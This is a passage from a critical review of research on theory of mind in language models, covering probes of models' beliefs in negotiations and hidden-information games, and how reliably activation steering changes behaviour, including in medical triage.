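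Li, Shi and Deng also seem to have tested the encoder on persuasion dialogues it had seen in training. PersuasiveToM has equal numbers of belief questions about persuaders and the people they are persuading, apparently one of each per turn. If the researchers had put each whole dialogue in either the training set or the test set, the test set would have equal numbers too, but their published percentages imply 369 questions of one kind and 406 of the other. They must therefore have split the data by question. With about 28 questions per dialogue, nearly every test dialogue would then also have appeared in training. Bob wants the same thing in every turn, so an encoder that had learned the answer for one turn could reuse it for the others.

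### Scoring the replies

Li, Shi and Deng had each method write the next message in 100 negotiations cut off near the beginning, middle or end. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and three graduate students scored each message from 0 to 1 for theory of mind, coherence and negotiation strategy.

The experiments compared CoSToM with five alternatives. The zero-shot baseline is the original model with a prompt. MindDial first writes out what the partner believes, wants and intends, then uses this to write a reply. One version of MindDial uses prompts alone, and another is fine-tuned on the same questions as CoSToM. Full-layer LoRA also uses those questions but trains adapters throughout the decoder. The LatentQA baseline trains the decoder rather than the encoder.

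The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B. Each cell gives the scores from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and the human judges, in that order.

| Method | Theory of mind | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.081 / 0.179 / 0.165 | 0.315 / 0.441 / 0.430 | 0.294 / 0.472 / 0.460 |
| MindDial, prompt only | 0.306 / 0.279 / 0.275 | 0.575 / 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.440 / 0.464 / 0.475 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.405 / 0.348 / 0.360 | 0.578 / 0.542 / 0.545 | 0.452 / 0.507 / 0.515 |
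| Full-layer LoRA | 0.245 / 0.297 / 0.310 | 0.511 / 0.542 / 0.535 | 0.467 / 0.576 / 0.560 |
| LatentQA | 0.221 / 0.155 / 0.185 | 0.359 / 0.326 / 0.340 | 0.271 / 0.302 / 0.315 |
| CoSToM | 0.499 / 0.467 / 0.485 | 0.629 / 0.524 / 0.580 | 0.598 / 0.571 / 0.595 |

CoSToM has the highest theory-of-mind score from all three judges for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, in the negotiations and in 200 persuasion dialogues. In the negotiations, the human judges' score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.140 to 0.565. Counting coherence and strategy scores as well, CoSToM comes first in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions are GPT-5.1's scores for Llama on coherence in both datasets and on strategy in the negotiations. Full-layer LoRA leads in all three, tied with fine-tuned MindDial on coherence in the negotiations.

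The paper gives no margins of error, so small differences such as 0.571 against 0.576 may be due to chance. One row of the persuasion results also probably contains a copying error, because fine-tuned MindDial has exactly the same three scores from Llama-3.3-70B whether the underlying model is Llama or Qwen.

A larger problem is that, in the negotiations, the scoring guide for theory of mind gives full marks only to replies that put the partner's state of mind into words, for example with "You believe that...". A reply without any psychological phrasing gets 0. If a partner wants firewood, the reply "You take the firewood and I'll take the water" would get 0, although the model in the opening example should have done just this. The human judges used the same guide, so their agreement with the language models doesn't remove the problem.

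The persuasion results suggest that phrasing matters a lot. For Llama, GPT-5.1 scored CoSToM at 0.703 for theory of mind and full-layer LoRA at only 0.367. But it scored their persuasion strategies almost equally, at 0.744 and 0.729, and rated full-layer LoRA as more coherent. Either understanding the other person hardly helps with persuasion, or the theory-of-mind score largely measures whether a reply mentions that person's thoughts.

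The strategy score is therefore more relevant to the opening example, but it rose by less. In the negotiations, GPT-5.1's score for Llama rose from 0.472 to 0.571, and the human score rose from 0.460 to 0.595. Even this score is based on a single message rather than the deal it leads to. Counting how often each method offers the item the partner wants most would have been a simple and more objective test.

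The experiment also doesn't recreate the opening example, in which the model failed with a generic instruction and succeeded when the prompt mentioned mental states. The sample prompt for the negotiation replies already includes an instruction to write the message "considering the other agent's desires". If the zero-shot baseline received this prompt, as the paper suggests, it scored poorly even with the kind of help that was enough in the opening example.

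Some errors in these dialogues have little to do with theory of mind. In one persuasion dialogue, Bob is trying to interest Alice in electric violins, and she asks what professional violinists think of them. Qwen's zero-shot reply addresses Alice as Bob, although Qwen was supposed to be writing as Bob. The LatentQA version starts recommending electric guitars. CoSToM's reply acknowledges that players are attached to wooden violins and mentions a friend who is a classical violinist.

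### Whether the adapters brought out an ability

Li, Shi and Deng conclude that language models possess theory of mind and that CoSToM brings it out in their behaviour. They also argue that social reasoning must be localised in a few layers, because CoSToM outperforms full-layer LoRA.

The comparison with full-layer LoRA can't isolate the effect of localisation, because the two methods differ in more than the layers they train. Full-layer LoRA trains the part of the model that writes the reply on question answering, which may make it worse at conversation, whereas CoSToM leaves that part unchanged. A test of localisation could keep the two-copy arrangement and train adapters in different groups of encoder layers.

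It is also uncertain whether CoSToM brings out an existing ability. Unlike a fixed vector, its adapters can supply information about a particular dialogue. Li, Shi and Deng trained them on 1,335 labelled negotiation examples and 10,355 labelled persuasion questions. The encoder may have learned from these to identify preferences that it couldn't identify before. Scores after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would help show how much it had to learn.

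The best answer to this objection is that the encoder was trained on questions about mental states, not on dialogue replies, and the decoder that writes the replies received no training. If the replies improved because the decoder used clearer information about the partner, the decoder must already have been able to turn "she wants firewood" into a suitable offer. On this view, the encoder learned to mark preferences more clearly, which let the decoder use an ability it already had.

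Chan and colleagues found some evidence that models can use correct information about negotiators' desires and beliefs. They asked six models to identify the strategy behind each utterance in a negotiation, with and without this information in the prompt, and every model did better with it. GPT-4's score rose from 26.3 to 32.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly added strategies. Its score was still low, so lacking this information was only part of its difficulty.

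Alternatively, CoSToM's training may mainly have made the decoder talk about mental states. The training answers describe what people want, believe and intend, and the scoring guide rewards replies that do the same. Li, Shi and Deng could check this by training another encoder on answers from the wrong dialogues. If its replies also scored higher on theory of mind, much of the gain would be stylistic.

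The paper reports how well the decoder answers questions with an untrained encoder, but not how well it writes replies with one. Without that result, we cannot tell how much of the improvement in the replies comes from training and how much from using two copies.

### Steering towards a particular preference

Jafari and colleagues' earlier experiment comes closer to testing whether a represented preference influences a reply. After training a LatentQA decoder, they chose a target answer for it, such as "water is a high priority for the assistant" (the participant the model plays). They then adjusted the first 16 layers of the original model to make the decoder more likely to give that answer. The adjusted model wrote the next message without the decoder. CoSToM's LatentQA baseline instead has the trained decoder write the reply, so its poor scores are weak evidence of how well Jafari and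 colleagues' method works.

Three language models, o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether the adjusted or the original model's message was closer to what the person had written. The adjusted 3-billion-parameter model won 67% of its decided comparisons, and the adjusted 8-billion-parameter model won 63%. The paper's abstract gives these figures the other way round, but according to its discussion, the smaller model often improved more.

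The adjusted model had an advantage because the researchers used the labels on the real conversation to choose what to steer it towards. If the person's next message showed empathy, for instance, they steered the model towards empathy and then compared its message with the person's. To find out whether changing the activations adds anything, they would have to give the original model the same label in its prompt.

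The original model also sometimes broke character. In two of the printed examples, it calls itself a digital AI assistant, and in one of these it adds that it can't join the camping trip. Part of the adjusted model's success may therefore come from staying in character. However, steering the model towards a particular intention sometimes made it ignore the rest of the conversation.

Only some of these experiments concern theory of mind in the usual sense. The questions about desire and intention concern the assistant's own goals, while the question about belief concerns which item the assistant thinks the other person wants most. In one belief example, the researchers steered the model towards believing that the other person wanted firewood. The unsteered model changed the subject to water and food. The steered model replied that both sides needed firewood and proposed that each take two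 packages, although there were only three to share.

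## Games with hidden information

The best reply in a negotiation is hard to identify, so Li, Shi and Deng relied on judges' scores. In a game with fixed payoffs, researchers can calculate the best move and compare it with the model's. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They report an observation-belief gap, which is the difference between what is true in the game and what the model believes about it, and a belief-action gap, which is the model's failure to choose the move that its beliefs imply.

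### The three games

In the repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent choose action A or B at the same time, and a table visible to both gives the points for each combination. The model has to infer the opponent's fixed strategy, such as playing A 63% of the time, from up to 30 earlier rounds. To test what models infer, the researchers generated both players' earlier moves at random, so the model reads a history of rounds it did not play.

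Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn described in 1950, is a simplified poker with two players and three cards. Sobotka and colleagues enlarged it to three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. Each player sees only her own card, and the player with the highest card among those who haven't folded wins.

The Chameleon is a party game in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them also know the secret word, but the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word. If the word is "industrial revolution", the clue "factory" shows that a player knows it but may also reveal the word to the chameleon.

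Only some of these games involve reasoning about other minds. An opponent who plays A 63% of the time whatever happens is more like a biased coin than a person with beliefs. Poker and The Chameleon are closer to Noor's story, because the players know different things and act on what they know.

### Decoded beliefs and stated beliefs

The researchers trained linear probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They use "internal belief" for what a probe decodes and "verbal belief" for what the model says when asked about the same hidden information. The table shows which was more accurate.

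| Game | What the model has to infer | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | The opponent's strategy | Probe |
| Matrix game | The Nash equilibrium | Probe |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated belief |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium isn't hidden information, but the model has to work it out from the payoffs.

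The Chameleon is the exception for a technical reason. Each category in the game has its own 16 words, and the researchers didn't train a probe for them but measured how closely the model's activation matched its vector for each word. This method is cruder than a probe, so its poor result doesn't show that the model states the secret word better than it represents it.

In the four other comparisons, the probe had the advantage of training on examples with the right answers attached (about 2,600 games per probe for the matrix games), while the model had to answer without examples. This matters for the opponent's strategy, because the researchers asked the model for the "most likely policy". Suppose the opponent has played A in both rounds so far. The strategy that best fits these moves is to play A every time, so 100% is a correct reply. But the researchers drew strategies evenly between 0%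 and 100%, and opponents who start with two As go on to play A 75% of the time on average. A probe can learn this from its training games. An estimate of 75% will be wrong by 16 percentage points on average, and an estimate of 100% by 25. This difference shrinks as more rounds are played, and it doesn't apply to the poker cards or the chameleon's identity.

The researchers also told the model to answer without reasoning. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, were much more accurate in almost every setting. Some of the observation-belief gap may therefore come from the answer format rather than from knowledge that the models can't put into words.

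Other details of the set-up mattered less. The probes generally kept their advantage when Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions or presented the matrix game as a choice between business strategies. They used compressed versions of the two larger models to save memory, but tests on uncompressed Qwen3 models gave similar results.

### Inferences that take several steps

In another experiment, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to infer which one it faced. The researchers varied how many steps this inference took.

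| Steps | How the types differ | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often they play A | Compare the opponent's past moves with two stated strategies |
| 2 | How often they play A in blue rounds and in red rounds | Do this separately for each colour |
| 3 | Their payoffs | Work out each type's equilibrium strategy, then compare |

With one step, probes on the larger models were over 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With two steps, accuracy dropped below 65%, and with three it levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. The accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way, so using linear probes can't fully explain the result.

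The evidence may also be weaker in the three-step version. In the sample one-step prompt, the two types play A 28% and 63% of the time. In the sample three-step prompt, their equilibrium strategies work out to about 51% and 70%, which makes the types harder to tell apart. After 15 rounds, an ideal observer would identify the right type 92% of the time in the one-step example but only 78% in the three-step one. Comparing the models with an ideal observer in every game would show how much of the decline comes from the reasoning.

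The open-weight models' drop from one step to two is better evidence of a reasoning failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two steps than with one, probably because a second pair of strategies gives more ways to tell the types apart. The open-weight models did worse even though they had the same extra information.

The researchers also measured how often models chose the best action against the opponent's true type, now with the payoffs included in all three versions. The rate was lower with two steps than with one, but with three steps it rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, even though the type was hardest to decode in that version. They suggest that the models may choose directly from the history and payoffs, without working out the type.

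Another possible explanation is how the researchers scored ties between actions. In games like the one in the sample prompt, a player who mixes A and B in equilibrium proportions makes both of her opponent's actions equally good. Against the first type in that prompt, the model would average 6.37 points whichever action it chose. Neither action is wrong in such a game, so the success rate depends on the scoring rule for ties, which the paper doesn't explain. Ties can't fully explain the sharp rise, because the paper reports it only for the two larger models.

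### Bayesian updating over many rounds

Beliefs about an opponent should change with each new move, and Bayes' rule gives the right size of each change. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced a measure of how closely a model follows it:

expected update = log [ *P*(new evidence | type 2) ÷ *P*(new evidence | type 1) ]

observed update = log-odds of type 2 after the evidence − log-odds of type 2 before it

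Bayesian coherence coefficient = correlation between the expected and observed updates

Suppose a type 1 opponent plays A 28% of the time, a type 2 opponent plays it 63% of the time, and the model considers the two types equally likely. The opponent then plays A. Type 2 is 0.63 ÷ 0.28 = 2.25 times as likely as type 1 to play A, so the expected update is log 2.25 = 0.81, and the model should now give type 2 a probability of 69%. If it moves only to 60%, the observed update is log 1.5 = 0.41, half of what it should be.

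A model whose updates were always half as large as they should be would still have a coefficient of 1, because its updates would be perfectly correlated with the right ones. However, the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates would be 0.5 instead of 1. Imran and colleagues tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters and found slopes below 1 in all of them. Larger models generally had higher coefficients.

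Sobotka and colleagues applied the measure to decoded and stated beliefs. Llama's decoded beliefs had a slope of about 1 early in the matrix games, but the slope later fell below 1, meaning the beliefs changed too little with each new move. For decoded beliefs, the coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs were less coherent from the start and also drifted. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted more slowly.

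In the matrix games, a model could produce this drift by tracking the share of rounds in which the opponent plays A. Each new move changes that share less as the history grows. But when the model only has to decide between two known types, an A in round 15 should shift the log-odds as much as an A in round 1. Tracking the share would make sense against an opponent with an unknown strategy, so the drift may come from a method suited to that slightly different problem.

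In poker and The Chameleon, no formula gives the probability of a bet or a clue, so the researchers used the language model's own probabilities, for example how likely it would be to call a bet if it held card 12. The coefficient therefore measures whether the beliefs fit the model's expectations about play, which may be wrong.

In round 15, a probe on Llama learned to decode the opponent's first and latest moves after about 20 passes through the training data, but took longer to learn the ones in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and cheating in the middle. However, how quickly a probe learns to decode a move doesn't show how much weight the model gives it.

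### Payoffs from acting on the decoded belief

To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers asked how many points a player would win by always choosing the best response to the decoded belief:

best response = the action *a* with the highest value of Σ *P*(opponent plays *a*′) × payoff(*a*, *a*′), summed over the opponent's actions *a*′

The payoffs in this example come from one of the paper's prompts, and the opponent's strategy of playing A 70% of the time is an assumption.

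| Model's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 9.1 | 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32 |
| B | 8.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21 |

The best response is B. Choosing at random would earn 6.27 on average. The decoded belief doesn't have to be precise, because B is better whenever the opponent plays A more than about 51% of the time.

In about 95% of 1,000 games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's play. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, which in the example would mean choosing B 67% of the time and earning 6.59. The best response to the models' stated beliefs also did better than their actual play.

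The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers averaged the model's payoff over its probabilities for A and B. Even if a model chose the better action 99% of the time, choosing it every time would count as an improvement. The figure therefore mainly shows that the decoded belief picks the better action in about 95% of games. The researchers report that their conclusion also holds when they count only the model's most probable action.

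A larger problem is that in many of the games, a player can choose the better action without predicting what the opponent will do. In another of the paper's prompts, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, so half of all games have a dominant action like this.

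This makes it possible to calculate how well a player would do without using the history. A player who treated the opponent's two actions as equally likely and picked the action with the higher average payoff would cover about 87% of the distance from random to optimal play, over all the payoffs and strategies the researchers could have drawn. The published figures imply that the best response to Llama's decoded belief covers about 97.5%. A player who knew nothing about the opponent would avoid most of Llama's shortfall, so most of it can't come from failing to use what Llama knows about the opponent. Llama seems to have trouble comparing the payoffs, or acting on the comparison.

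Part of the problem is that Llama prefers the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first, so the preference doesn't come from the order of the options. Similar preferences also complicated the results for DeepSeek-7B and several Llama-2 models on BigToM.

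A stricter test would include only games like the worked example, where the best action depends on the opponent. It would also compare the model with the player who ignores the history.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, could have earned more by following its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of the two-action games. In three-action games, the share rose to 28.1%. The researchers couldn't test its decoded beliefs because its weights aren't public.

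### Steering a belief and stating it in the prompt

The payoff comparison doesn't show whether the decoded belief influences the model's choice. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues used the probes' weights as steering vectors. In a matrix game, for example, they might steer the model towards believing that the opponent usually plays A. They then compared the steered model's play with the unsteered model's play against an opponent who did usually play A.

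In the matrix games, steering moved the model's play towards this target in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss was only about 50%. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but the researchers had not trained a probe for the secret word, so they had no well-tested direction to use.

The matrix-game result suggests that the vector does more than push the model towards one letter. The payoffs differ from game to game, so believing that the opponent plays A should make the model choose A in some games and B in others, and a push towards one letter would help about as often as it hurt. A habit of copying the opponent could still explain some of the effect, but the probability that Llama or Qwen3 plays A correlated only weakly (below 0.15) with the decoded probability that the opponent does. The paper doesn't report a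 test with random vectors, and a count of successful trials doesn't show how much the model's play changed.

The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' play substantially and weakened Llama's preference for the letter A, but it didn't reliably raise the models' payoffs. Similar reminders often worked in SimpleToM, where the right prediction was only one short step from what the character knew. In a matrix game, a model that has been told the belief still has to calculate and compare two expected payoffs.

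An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), describes a similar problem in The Chameleon. Models that knew the secret word could work out who the chameleon was, but they still lost because their clues revealed too much. Instructions to conceal more or less shifted the models' activations along a single direction. Steering along that direction made the models conceal more than instructions alone could. The direction represents a way of playing rather than a belief, which may be why steering had a clearer effect here.

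### Whether the decoded information is a belief

A probe could succeed by adding up the opponent's moves itself. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues applied the raw-input test, training a linear predictor on the moves and payoffs stated in the prompt instead of Llama's activations. This predictor did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did much better. This suggests that Llama's processing had made both easier to read, although the researchers didn't compare Llama with an untrained network.

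For the opponent's strategy, the raw-history predictor was almost as accurate as the probe, unsurprisingly, since counting the opponent's moves gives a good estimate. In Llama and Qwen3, the probe for this quantity also worked best at layer 10, the earliest layer the researchers tried. The payoff comparison relies on this same quantity, so it is stronger evidence that the activations contain usable information about the opponent than that the model inferred the opponent's strategy.

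The researchers reply that their definition doesn't require such an inference. They define an internal belief as an estimate of a hidden variable that a linear probe can read from the activations leading to the model's choice. The game fixes the variable's true value, so they judge beliefs mainly by accuracy, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. They don't require the model to use the estimate, because whether it does is the question they are studying.

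They also argue that linear probes are a fair standard because almost every part of a transformer begins by applying a linear operation to the residual stream, so anything a linear probe can read is available to the next part of the model. Even if the model's choice depends on some richer representation, the accurate estimate is available and the model fails to benefit from it. The payoff comparison would hold in either case because it doesn't involve changing the activations.

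This position is consistent, but it makes the belief-action gap a weaker claim than the name suggests. It counts anything a linear probe can extract as a "belief", including a tally the model never uses. The gap then shows that the model could have played better with the available information. To show that the model failed to express knowledge it had, the researchers would also need evidence that it uses the estimate for something, and their only direct evidence is the moderate effect of steering.

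In Llama, probe accuracy for the opponent's type jumped around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order gives some further support to the idea that the model infers the type and then acts on it, but it is only a correlation. The type remained readable in the later layers, so the model doesn't seem to lose the information before it chooses an action.

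### Beliefs inferred from answers alone

Other researchers ask whether a belief helps to predict a model's behaviour, and leave aside what is inside the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities that models stated in medical cases with the decisions they made when asked separately. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about a diagnosis, its decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. For example, suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of a disease but recommends treatment for only one group. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the model's decisions reflected something that its stated probabilities left out. The researchers found such discrepancies, but they were small in the strongest models.

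In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) extended this approach to many decisions at once. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average response. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely the answer was and 13 that required a decision that depended on it.

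Some decisions came with a threshold, such as voting to eliminate Jamie if the chance *p* that she is a werewolf is at least 20%. Others presented the same choice as a bet that wins 4 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 if she isn't. The bet gains points on average when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. A third version made sparing a werewolf four times as bad as eliminating an innocent player.

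Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers:

log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × log-odds of *z*

Here α and β are constants for each decision, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The researchers estimated the constants from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, or inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

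For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where chance would give 50%. They explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

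Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have a consistent belief but apply the wrong threshold to it. The wording had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they show thresholds.

These results don't necessarily contradict the belief-action gap, even though both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, because Smolin and Wilder measure whether decisions are predictable, not whether they are good. If a model accepted bets only when its belief was above 50%, its choices would be easy to predict, but it would still turn down many profitable bets. Their method also can't detect knowledge that affects none of the answers, so a probe might still find something more accurate. Llama gave usable answers to all 16 questions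 in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and its results there leave out the rest.

The prompts also differed, which may matter more. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before every answer, while Sobotka and colleagues made the open-weight models answer with a single letter. Reasoning lets a model write down its belief and then use it, but it can also change the belief. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning.

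In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured which type of opponent it considered most likely and whether it was inclined to cooperate or defect. For all five types of opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in action more strongly than the reverse. Against an opponent who always cooperated, the belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the choice of action only near the end.

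In these games, poor play often came from a wrong belief about the opponent. When the opponent copied the model's previous move, the model often mistook it for one that always defects, and then defected too. A wrong belief did little harm against an opponent that played at random. The model identified this opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best action, defecting, an average probability of 87%.

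In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the opponent who copied its moves, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning. The model may have found the answer and then abandoned it, or its belief may have fluctuated among a few options and matched the right one by chance. Das and Dube measured the belief after every sentence, so chance matches would be common if it fluctuated.

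## How reliable steering is

Steering gave mixed results on theory-of-mind tests, partly because the tests were flawed. Experiments on other tasks help show how much of the problem comes from steering itself.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models' errors in medical triage. The model read a message about a patient and had to say whether it contained a hazard that called for action, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors had judged 144 of the 400 messages hazardous and 256 harmless. One doctor wrote half of the messages for the experiment, and the other half came from real patients.

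Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 of the hazards (45%) and correctly cleared 216 of the harmless messages (84%). Its discrimination score, the sum of the two rates minus 1, was 0.30. Steerling-8B, a model that routes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts, scored 0.05.

A linear probe on layer 23 of Qwen did much better. Given one hazardous and one harmless message, it would rate the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% detection rate from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. But the two figures measure different things. The probe classified about 96% of the messages correctly and the model about 70%, so the gap in accuracy is 26 points.

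Even the smaller gap may not reflect hidden knowledge. The probe was already 95.5% accurate at the earliest layer, so it may have relied mostly on which words a message contained. It may also have learned to recognise who wrote the message, because 66% of the doctor's messages contained a hazard but only 6% of the real ones did. Labelling all the doctor's messages hazardous and all the real ones harmless would be right 80% of the time. The paper doesn't report the probe's accuracy for the two sources separately.

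The researchers then tried several ways to correct the missed hazards. In Steerling, they overwrote the values of concepts associated with hazards. In Qwen, they added a vector equal to the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and raised the features most associated with hazards. The table shows how many errors each method fixed and how many correct detections it turned into errors. The Steerling figures cover only the doctor's messages.

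| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
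| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

When the researchers set randomly chosen concepts to zero, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its new answers hardly depended on its old ones. They had sampled the original answers with some randomness, so many answers might also have changed if they had asked the same questions again without intervening.

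None of the answers changed, whichever autoencoder features the researchers altered. They suggest that later layers compensated. But replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers, so a software fault is another possible explanation.

The best result, from the vector at layer 23 with strength 10, was a net gain of 15 detections, and it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same hazardous messages they tested it on, which probably makes it look better than it is. They also don't report how the steered model handled harmless messages. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent action for everyone would also correct many missed hazards and lose few correct detections. If steering caused 27 more false alarms among the 256 harmless messages, the discrimination score would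 be no higher than before.

The scoring program also marked some correct answers as wrong. It searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it counted a hazard as missed if the model wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Better scoring raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut its missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors that steering was supposed to fix were just differences in wording. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their results, because the same program scored the steered and unsteered answers. But the steering vector came from comparing answers that the program had marked right and wrong, so part of its effect may have been to change the model's phrasing.

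They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that passes suspicious cases to a person, which doesn't require the model to use the information or even to have worked it out. The alarm would still need testing on real messages alone, where recognising the doctor's style wouldn't help.

### Declining unanswerable questions

A 2026 experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found an even larger gap. A linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

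However, it also declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a question had an answer. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, and it may have declined many of them because it didn't know the answers. The unanswerable questions came from elsewhere, so the probe, like the one for triage, may have learned to recognise the source. A small language model judged which replies were refusals, and only 15 of its judgments were checked by hand.

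The experiment didn't include steering, but one result suggests that pushing activations in the "unanswerable" direction might not make the model decline more often. On average, activations lay slightly further in that direction for the unanswerable questions the model attempted than for those it declined, which is the opposite of what one would expect if such a push worked. This is only a correlation, so steering could still help.

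### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can help on average and still push many individual answers in the wrong direction. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. It used contrastive activation addition, the method that Bortoletto and colleagues later used for beliefs, to build vectors for 40 datasets, most of which test a single trait or behaviour each.

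One of the behaviours was a preference for immediate rewards. A question might offer a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week, and the vector was supposed to make the model favour the $10. Tan and colleagues measured the effect with two quantities:

propensity = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

steerability = slope of the best-fitting line of propensity against the vector's strength

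A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one answer against the other. If the propensity rises from −1 to 1 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the steerability is 2, and the probability of choosing the $10 rises from 27% to 73%. A negative steerability means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

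For several behaviours, steerability was negative on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on the letter of the desired answer, with some vectors working better when it was A and others when it was B. The researchers had balanced the letters when building the vectors, which should have prevented them from favouring one letter. Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter wouldn't remove this effect, because the letter affects how much steering changes the answer. BigToM's two-option questions could have the same problem.

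Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar variation across 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and between 3% and 50% for individual behaviours.

They also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. No kind was clearly better than the others, but the vectors for a single behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. It is therefore risky to treat one successful vector as the model's own representation of a behaviour.

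### Predicting failure from the activations

In a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training activations that a vector will be unreliable. One measure is directional agreement:

directional agreement = average cosine similarity between each training pair's difference and the steering vector

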